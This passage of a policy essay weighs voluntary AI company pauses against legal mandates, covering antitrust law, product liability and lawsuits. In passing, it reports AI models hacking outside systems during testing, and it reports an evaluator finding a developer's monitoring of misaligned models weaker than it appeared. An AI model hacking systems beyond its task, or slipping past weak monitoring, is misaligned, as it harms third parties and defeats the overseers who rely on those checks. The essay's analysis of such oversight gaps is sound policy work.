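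OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so it still had a way to raise money.

Anyone could see that GPT-6.1 Astra was not released in October. Confirming that a training run has stopped is much harder, because training happens inside a company's own data centres. The public therefore has to rely mainly on OpenAI's statements about both training pauses.

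### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay on 30 November, in the essay where he also proposed a law. The delay applies to pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which the model learns from a vast amount of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

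Besides delaying its next model, Anthropic has moved staff from capabilities work to safety and security. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees from its core capability teams, and that more than 100 others are now following, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the company repaired more than 18,000 internal security flaws and built tightly restricted computing clusters that make its models harder to steal.

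Amodei argued that a six-week delay is "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company three months ahead would be giving up half its lead. The delay looks smaller relative to Anthropic's own speed. In November METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their developers, published an estimate that this speed had doubled in a year on well-specified tasks. At double the speed, if Anthropic stopped all capabilities work for six weeks, which it has not done, it would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old speed.

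Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise may have had other causes, since Anthropic was also in the news that day for a paper on breaking encryption, so it does not prove that investors reward restraint. But it is some evidence against the idea that markets always punish a company for slowing down.

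Outsiders have few ways to check the delay. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one commenter asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be spending the time on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that someone inside would blow the whistle. That is some protection, but it relies on an employee who knows the training schedule and is willing to risk their job. Amodei also disclosed the delay only on the last day of the month in which pretraining had been due to start.

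The 14-day waiting period, which Amodei calls an experiment and may lengthen, has a similar weakness, because it applies to models that advance the frontier and Anthropic decides which ones do. The delay is also modest. If such a model arrived every three months, the wait would cover about 15% of the time, and researchers could still use the previous model meanwhile. However, Anthropic adopted the rule weeks after announcing that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, so even a short wait could slow that acceleration.

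Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safeguards can keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Customers can verify this pause because they would notice a release. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei defended the company's record in October by citing decisions that included holding back Mythos for four months and turning away firms under Chinese control. Mowshowitz gives this record a mixed review, saying that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced by circumstances in ways that are not obvious.

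The embedded evaluators could eventually make such claims easier to trust. Anthropic granted outside evaluators permanent access in September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*), and Amodei wrote in November that they had begun work. With employee-like access, they could find out whether a training run had started or whether researchers were using a new model too early, though hosting them does not itself slow development.

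### Who has not followed

Constantin noted that Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models the day before Amodei's announcement. DeepMind was advertising a process that another leading company was trying to slow.

Meta's refusal of a voluntary safety scheme is the clearest, though it predates the current dispute. In July 2025 Meta declined to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the EU's AI Act. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act still applied to both companies, but the code did not bind companies that stayed out, and neither would a slowdown by agreement.

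### Two readings of the pauses

Supporters of the free-choice argument can fairly point to real sacrifices by companies. Anthropic delayed its next model even though no rival had promised to do the same, which a company in a simple prisoner's dilemma would not do. OpenAI dropped a model because of its own test results. Either restraint hurts a company less than proponents of a mandate suppose, or the people running these companies care about more than profit.

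Proponents can reply that the pauses lasted days or weeks, that the company alone decided when to end them, and that both of OpenAI's training pauses followed incidents. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI paused only after the hacking, despite the earlier warnings.

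The companies also acted while Congress was considering laws to bind them. One LessWrong commenter observed that Anthropic's six weeks run until about the time the new Congress is seated, and worried that the delay was a feint. There is no evidence for that, and Amodei is asking for a stricter law. Still, these cases can't show how companies would behave if they knew no law was coming.

Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, explained why a sincere company would slow down only so far. Suppose its leaders think AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if they develop it quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then be a bad choice even for people who take the danger seriously, and the best speed is "neither too fast, nor slower than everyone else". The pauses of 2026 fit this description, as no company has so far lost its place at the frontier because of one. They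 show that companies will accept delays of weeks without a law, but not whether one would accept a delay that let a rival overtake it, which is when a mandate would matter most.

### The White House Accord

OpenAI's second pause was still under way on 29 September, when its president, Greg Brockman, joined five chief executives at the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence. The others were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk for xAI, and Huang of Nvidia. President Trump signed too. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it recommends for companies training and deploying frontier models:

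1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattack and from biological and chemical weapons. The company also makes sure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
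4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. For now the Accord creates no legal duty, sets no penalty for a company that breaks it, and has no body to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding." When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

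*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies already had several of the practices in place. It also notes that such controls do not always work, as the Hugging Face breach showed. The outside audit is probably the most useful of the four layers.

Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, while Amodei called the Accord only "a start". It is barely a start on pacing. All four of its layers concern whether a company's controls work, not how fast its models improve, so a company could comply in full while improving its models twice as fast.

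### The bill that one senator blocked

On the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, requested unanimous consent to pass a bill that would have made some of this compulsory. Under that procedure, the Senate passes a bill without a recorded vote as long as no senator objects. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, which blocked the request, and the Senate never voted on the bill itself.

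Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes a proposed AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that would have set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have had to adopt safety plans, give the board access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

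Cruz said he shared the safety concerns and was working on his own bill on catastrophic risk with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. He did not argue that companies could be left to themselves, but he thought Warner's bill gave the board and the department too much power, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and he warned against legislating hastily during a race with China.

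Senator Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, challenged voluntary restraint by asking whether anyone trusted companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" to regulate themselves when they could maximise their value instead. Anthropic announced its pretraining delay two months later, eleven days after its shares began trading. A supporter of Schatz could note that the company waited until the share sale was over, while a critic could reply that it slowed down just after taking on public shareholders it had to satisfy.

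Republicans were divided, and Senator Josh Hawley called that day for mandatory national security testing before deployment. But Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that bipartisan talks had stalled and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election. Warner promised to keep pushing, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026).

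### How companies kept earlier promises

The Accord follows two similar sets of promises, and researchers have scored both. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights, and nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into a rubric and scored all sixteen companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero.

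Scoring by disclosure may be unfair to a company that guards its weights well but doesn't say how. But a promise kept in secret is of little use to a rival deciding whether to slow down. Anthropic, one of the original seven companies, promised to invest in protecting its weights, and more than three years later it gave better protection of them as a main reason for its delay.

The second set dates from May 2024, when sixteen companies voluntarily signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks defining which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

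In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one. They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%, so most could have improved a good deal by copying one another. These scores are for written plans, and a company might behave better or worse than its plan.

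The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* looked at conduct as well as documents. Independent experts graded eight companies, and none scored above a C+ overall or a D for preparing against existential risk. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so companies may doubt its criteria, but its low marks are similar to those in the other two studies. All three studies predate the pauses of 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic would probably score higher now on some points.

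### Pledges to stop, and their exits

A company can change a commitment it made voluntarily. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. The October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the total risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government for regulation.

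OpenAI added a similar clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are stricter than an unconditional right to match a rival's weaker safeguards, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

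In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its original promise to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors kept going. Under the replacement, as quoted in *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a fictional scenario posted on LessWrong, Anthropic is to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it has lost its lead.

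The second condition limits the delay to the length of the company's lead. A company two months ahead has to wait at most two months, however dangerous its model, and a company level with its rivals does not have to wait at all. Given Amodei's own estimate of the gaps between US companies, the policy could rarely require a delay of more than a few months. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the size of the lead also limits how careful the leader can be.

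In the scenario, Anthropic's safety researchers find that their main arguments for a model's safety have failed. The company delays, but it loses perhaps $2 billion of its valuation a day, or about $120 billion over two months. Under that pressure it probably looks for the cheapest fix. The figures are guesses, and Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a real delay. But that delay was a precaution, and investors might react very differently to one that followed evidence of a dangerous model.

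These exits are the best evidence in the record for a mandate, because the two companies that have done most to restrain themselves have both said in writing that their restraint may depend on what their rivals do. A supporter of Sacks could answer that an agreement among the companies would get rivals to show the same restraint without a law.

### METR's review and the question of its independence

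Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, and in October METR reviewed one section of the latest. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

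A risk that is low only because models have limited capability will not stay low by itself as they improve. METR's verdict therefore supports the case for giving safety work time to catch up, though it does not show that a law is needed to provide that time. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, which discusses METR's questions, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's safety culture as relatively strong but still inadequate. He thinks the company looks good to people who believe competence and care will solve the problem, but much worse to those who believe the problem is harder than that.

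Sacks has challenged METR's independence. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. It also needs their permission to see anything that is not public. Anthropic invited METR to review internal data and interview staff for its November estimate of the company's speed. An evaluator that depends on companies for access has a reason to avoid offending them. It might also be inclined to overstate the risk, since people who choose to work on catastrophic risk tend to take it seriously. The October review does not fit either suspicion well, because METR severely criticised the methods of the company it was reviewing and still agreed that the risk was low.

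The dispute also matters to Sacks's own position, because the Accord he praised relies on independent outside auditors, and few organisations have METR's experience of examining frontier companies from the inside. Amodei's proposed law would bar companies from turning testers away. Until a rule like that exists, outside evaluators see only what a company agrees to show them.

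## Antitrust law and product liability

Sacks's September post rests on two legal claims. Constantin reported that he told the companies to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Talking Points Memo quotes him as also telling them to stop pretending they need "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". If he is right on both counts, companies can already slow down lawfully, and the threat of lawsuits gives them a reason to.

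His antitrust claim is right about a company acting alone and about most joint safety work, but it is doubtful when applied to the agreement not to build superintelligence that he recommended in the same post. His liability claim is fairly strong for ordinary injuries but weak for a catastrophe, because no company could pay the damages.

### Agreements and independent decisions

The core US antitrust laws are the Sherman Act of 1890 and the Clayton and Federal Trade Commission Acts of 1914, as *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* explains. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. A violation can be a crime, and anyone it injures in their business or property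 can sue for three times their loss.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so Anthropic did not break it by deciding on its own to delay a model for six weeks. OpenAI would also be acting lawfully if it read Anthropic's announcement and independently chose to delay a model. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and the Supreme Court held in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) that it does not by itself violate the Act.

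But companies can make an agreement without signing anything or even meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two Texas cinema chains sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight and asked each to impose the same restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The distributors largely complied. The Court held that knowing he was inviting joint action and taking part in it was enough to show an agreement. An essay that invites rivals to slow down, followed by public acceptances the same day, somewhat resembles that letter.

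Inviting a competitor to coordinate can bring antitrust action even if the competitor never accepts. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to signal the terms on which it would end a price war. So "we will slow down if you do" is legally riskier than "we are slowing down". This is a problem for voluntary restraint, because the conditional promise is the useful one in an assurance game.

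### Two ways of judging an agreement

Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal in themselves, or "per se" illegal, mainly agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output. The companies cannot defend such an agreement by showing that it did no harm.

Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The companies can then show that it also helped competition, for instance by making a better product possible. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

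It is unclear which test a court would apply to a joint slowdown. A plaintiff could argue that limiting how fast a product improves is much like limiting output. The companies could reply that courts automatically condemn only practices they know well, and that no court has yet ruled on an agreement to pace AI.

A partial precedent dates from 1969, when the Justice Department accused the four largest US carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment for cars. The parties settled, so no court ruled on the charge. The carmakers were allegedly holding back a technology that protected the public, whereas AI companies would be holding back one they consider dangerous. Still, the case shows that officials can treat an agreement to slow innovation as an antitrust offence even when it does not mention prices.

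### The engineers' safety defence

The companies would naturally defend a slowdown by arguing that competition was making AI unsafe. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

The society's code of ethics barred members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do cheap, careless work, and that people would die when the structures failed. The trial court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real, and the Supreme Court agreed that no such finding was needed. The Court held that under the rule of reason, companies cannot offer a defence "based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". It noted that many products can cause serious harm, and that judges cannot protect the public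 by granting their makers monopoly privileges.

Amodei's case for pacing is close to the engineers' argument, since he holds that commercial pressure makes companies go faster than is safe. A court that follows the 1978 decision strictly could accept all of his account of the danger and still refuse to count it in favour of a pacing agreement.

The companies would do better to argue that a particular agreement makes competition work properly. Customers cannot easily tell how safe a model is, so a common safety test could help them compare models and give developers more reason to compete on safety. This argument suits shared tests and standards, but it is harder to apply to a rule requiring everyone to wait 60 days before using a new model in research, which customers never see.

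Experts disagree about how far the 1978 decision reaches. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), antitrust specialists anonymously answered a question about this kind of slowdown. One thought the ordinary rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another objected that officials would end up weighing lost competition against safety, which the 1978 decision arguably forbids and which antitrust agencies have no expertise in.

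The likely legal position depends a good deal on what the companies do:

| Conduct | Likely position under section 1 |
|---|---|
| One company delays its own model | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Several companies each decide separately to delay | Lawful, unless evidence points to an agreement |
| Companies share security flaws and methods of testing | Usually lawful under the rule of reason |
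| Companies adopt a common safety standard | Usually lawful if the standard is open and does not exclude rivals unfairly |
| Companies agree on a waiting period or a limit on capabilities | Doubtful |
| Companies obey a waiting period set by Congress | Lawful, because they are following a statute |

### Why a statute changes the answer

If Congress imposed a waiting period, developers could comply without agreeing on anything with their rivals. Congress can also authorise private agreements, as it has long done for farmers' cooperatives. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out certain voluntary agreements that the government has approved for national defence. The president must first determine that there is a direct threat to defence or preparedness, so this route depends on an administration that wants to use it.

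Informal encouragement from officials does not exempt companies from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal employees had known about their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court replied that the scheme would not be lawful even if officials had "winked at" it. So the president's signature on the White House Accord would not protect the six companies if they used their regular meetings to agree on a pace. The Accord itself sets no pace, so it carries little of this risk.

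Companies may lobby together, because the Supreme Court does not treat a joint appeal to government as an antitrust violation. The employees' July letter was such an appeal. Companies can therefore safely ask Congress together for a mandate, but they take a legal risk if they make the private agreement that Sacks prefers.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent all paid subscribers in the country.

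According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs allege that four competitors agreed to improve their products more slowly, so that subscribers would get less for their money than competition would have given them. The plaintiffs want triple damages, a court order against the alleged agreement, and a jury trial. They do not claim that the companies' safety fears are fake.

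The complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, and contains no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer, and the supportive replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis on the same day as the acceptance. They also cite the employees' July letter.

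The plaintiffs rely heavily on the companies' statements about antitrust law. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to Stan, the plaintiffs present Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent. This could discourage companies from raising legal doubts in public, even though it is better for everyone if they ask first.

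In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept a company's right to slow down by itself, to ask for regulation, or to seek an antitrust exemption. They object to what they call the "shortcut" of replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They therefore agree with Sacks that each company is free to slow down, but consider it illegal for the companies to follow his advice and "agree not to build".

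The companies did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked them for comment on 19 September. As of early December, news outlets had reported neither a formal answer to the complaint nor a ruling.

The case looks weak, partly because it is unclear what the companies agreed to. Public support for a policy proposal is not obviously a contract, and nobody named a speed, a date or a model. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to plead facts that plausibly suggest an agreement before a case can proceed. Lehane's remark is probably their best evidence, but the several weeks of work were probably lawful if they concerned test methods or security.

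Second, the subscribers have to show that they lost something, which means proving that progress would have been faster without the alleged agreement. METR's estimate that Anthropic's development speed had doubled in a year makes this harder to prove, as does OpenAI's release of a new model in November.

The companies' natural defence is that they expressed similar opinions and promised each other nothing. If that defence succeeds, it will also confirm that they did not agree to a voluntary slowdown in September. If it fails, the free-choice argument will no longer apply to companies slowing down together, because they will know that agreeing to do so can cost them triple damages. Either outcome somewhat weakens Sacks's case, though neither would stop a company from slowing down alone.

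### A narrow waiver or a licence for a cartel

An antitrust waiver lets competitors coordinate in ways that competition law would otherwise forbid. In September, Amodei said he thought it would help if the government mediated talks between companies "or at least" enabled them, and that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence".

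Altman and Amodei may both be right, because they were talking about different stages. Companies can begin a lot of safety work under existing law, as Altman said. But the second step of Amodei's plan includes limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and agreeing to such limits carries a serious antitrust risk. A waiver that covered only conversations would let companies discuss these limits without necessarily letting them adopt any.

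The request seems to have grown since. AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration is accusing the companies of seeking protection from competitors, a charge that critics also make against licensing. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But a company could sincerely ask for both if it wanted a slowdown by any available route.

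Sacks's cartel charge deserves serious attention even from people who trust the companies' motives. In the two-company game, each company does better when both slow down, just as companies do better when they fix prices together. An agreed slowdown could save them billions on computing power and let them sell each model for longer before replacing it. A safety pact differs from a cartel because it also makes the public better off, and the companies' eagerness to sign doesn't show whether it would.

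Companies have abused safety standards before. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic product, citing concerns about fire. The Supreme Court held that they could not escape antitrust law by presenting the vote as an attempt to influence government. One of the Chamber's specialists had this sort of history in mind when warning about anticompetitive standards set "under color of safety justifications".

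Members of both parties distrust the idea of a waiver. Senator Hawley, who supports mandatory national security testing, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for a waiver a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks.

A carefully written waiver could reduce the danger. It could cover named topics such as incidents, test results and waiting periods, forbid discussion of prices or customers, require a government official to attend, and expire after a year or two. These limits would answer much of the cartel charge, but the waiver would also resemble regulation, because an official would be supervising the companies' agreements.

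Sacks rejects both the waiver and an approval process. Without them, the only clearly lawful slowdown is one that each company chooses alone, and competition makes that the hardest option. So his cartel charge is a good argument against a private agreement but not an argument against a mandate. One of the Chamber's specialists opposed an exemption for AI and concluded that the best policy was to regulate in advance.

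### Asking the agencies first

Without a waiver, companies can still describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Most of the specialists who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but thought such guidance would help. One asked for "prompt (!)" replies. Quick replies are possible, since in 2020 both agencies promised answers within a week to companies cooperating on the Covid-19 pandemic.

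Companies can also notify the government of a joint research venture or a standards body under a 1984 statute that Congress later widened. Courts then apply the rule of reason and award only actual rather than triple damages. This protection helps companies build shared safety tests, but it does not cover the general limits on members' other research that pacing requires.

Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that frontier companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. He is very likely right about shared tests, incident reports and security. The agencies have not ruled out further collaboration, either. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations before judging them.

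An agency's letter describes how the agency intends to act, but it does not bind private plaintiffs or the courts. A favourable letter in August would not have prevented the *Buist* plaintiffs from suing in September. The next administration could also take a different position. Only Congress can give companies reliable protection for an agreement on pace, and if Congress is willing to act, it could impose the pace directly.

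### When liability works better than regulation

Product liability makes a company pay for injuries that its defective products cause. Sacks is right that this can make companies careful without an official telling them what to do. An engineer who expects the company to pay for every accident has a reason to look for flaws that no regulator has thought of.

Whether approval would supersede liability, as Sacks claims, depends on how Congress writes the law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked patients' claims under state law that its design was unsafe. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it held that approval of a drug's label did not block a patient's claim that the warning was inadequate. Amodei and Sacks both oppose weakening AI companies' existing liability.

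Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the standard way to choose between liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He compared them on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Knowledge of the risk and running costs usually favour liability, while the other two factors favour regulation when harms are large or hard to trace. These factors apply differently to a catastrophic AI accident than to an ordinary product defect.

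AI companies know far more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. But liability makes a company careful only about risks that it recognises, and METR's review raised doubts about how well Anthropic can recognise them. A chief executive who thinks catastrophe is close to impossible will spend little to prevent it, even if the company would be liable for all the damage. Government also has some knowledge that companies lack, such as intelligence about who is trying to build biological weapons. Evaluators embedded in the companies would further narrow the gap in knowledge.

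A company can't pay more in damages than it is worth, so liability may not make it bear all the risk it creates. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, which is a fifth of the expected harm.

Now suppose a delay would cost the company $20 billion and halve the chance of an accident. The delay would be worthwhile, because it would reduce expected harm by $25 billion. But it would reduce the company's own expected loss by only $5 billion, so a company that cared only about money would release the model on time. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would choose the delay.

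The shortfall is worse for smaller companies. A start-up worth $10 billion would bear at most 0.2% of the same loss. Once the harm passes $1 trillion, the larger company has no financial reason to care whether it reaches $2 trillion or $5 trillion. The company's value might also collapse just as the claims arrive. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI in June, puts AI at over a third of US market value, so a disaster that scared investors away from AI could shrink the assets available to pay victims.

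Liability still has some use in this example. An expected loss of $10 billion is a good reason to spend several billion on safety, and executives care about more than money.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that companies paid in advance for disasters they could never afford. In the example, the company would not have to pay for $40 billion of the expected harm. If a smaller accident with the same cause had a 20% chance of happening, punitive damages of $200 billion, which the company could survive, would cover that amount, since 20% of $200 billion is $40 billion.

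Weil's idea is clever, but existing law does not allow punitive damages on the scale it requires. Courts generally award them for outrageous conduct, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The Hugging Face attack was the sort of warning Weil has in mind, but it did so little economic damage that even nine times the compensation would be a small sum for OpenAI. Weil's remedy would therefore need new legislation, as pacing would. It also assumes that smaller accidents will come before a major one.

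After a large and visible disaster, many people would try to sue, but they would struggle to prove which model did the harm and whose it was. Even OpenAI was slow to connect the July intrusion to its own test, and a victim with fewer experts than Hugging Face might never have learned whom to blame. Tracing harm would be harder still if a criminal had modified an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Companies keep detailed logs, which help once a court can order their release. In the very worst cases, there might be no working courts to hear the claim.

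Liability costs little to run while nothing goes wrong, because courts become involved only after an injury, whereas a regulator has to inspect careful and careless companies alike. This difference normally favours liability for rare accidents. The advantage is smaller for AI than in most industries, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and a few dozen evaluators could cover them all. Litigation over a disaster with millions of victims would also be slow and expensive.

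Of Shavell's factors, a developer's inability to pay for the harm it causes matters most for catastrophic AI accidents, and it favours rules made in advance. Shavell thought that using both liability and regulation would often be best. But his factors do not favour pacing over other kinds of regulation, such as required insurance or compulsory testing, either of which might do more good per dollar than a waiting period.

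### The state suits

Lawsuits filed in 2026 are testing how well liability disciplines AI companies. Florida sued first, filing against OpenAI and Altman on 1 June. Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

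Private plaintiffs have brought more than a dozen other suits. In one, a woman alleges that GPT-4o encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026).

Liability is most likely to work in these cases, because the victims know who they are, the conversations leave a record, and OpenAI can afford to pay. If judgments or settlements lead OpenAI to change its products, that will be evidence for Sacks's position. If the cases drag on for years while the company replaces its models every few months, that will suggest courts are too slow. Either outcome would be weak evidence of how liability would handle an accident that bankrupts the defendant.

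California's suit of 16 November bears more directly on the dispute about pacing. The state alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A state can sue when victims are scattered or have each lost too little to sue themselves, so suits like this partly correct the weakness of liability under Shavell's third factor. A win for California would let officials punish a near miss, which is the most useful thing liability could do about catastrophic risk, though the size of any penalty will matter as much as the verdict.

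### Europe's new liability rules

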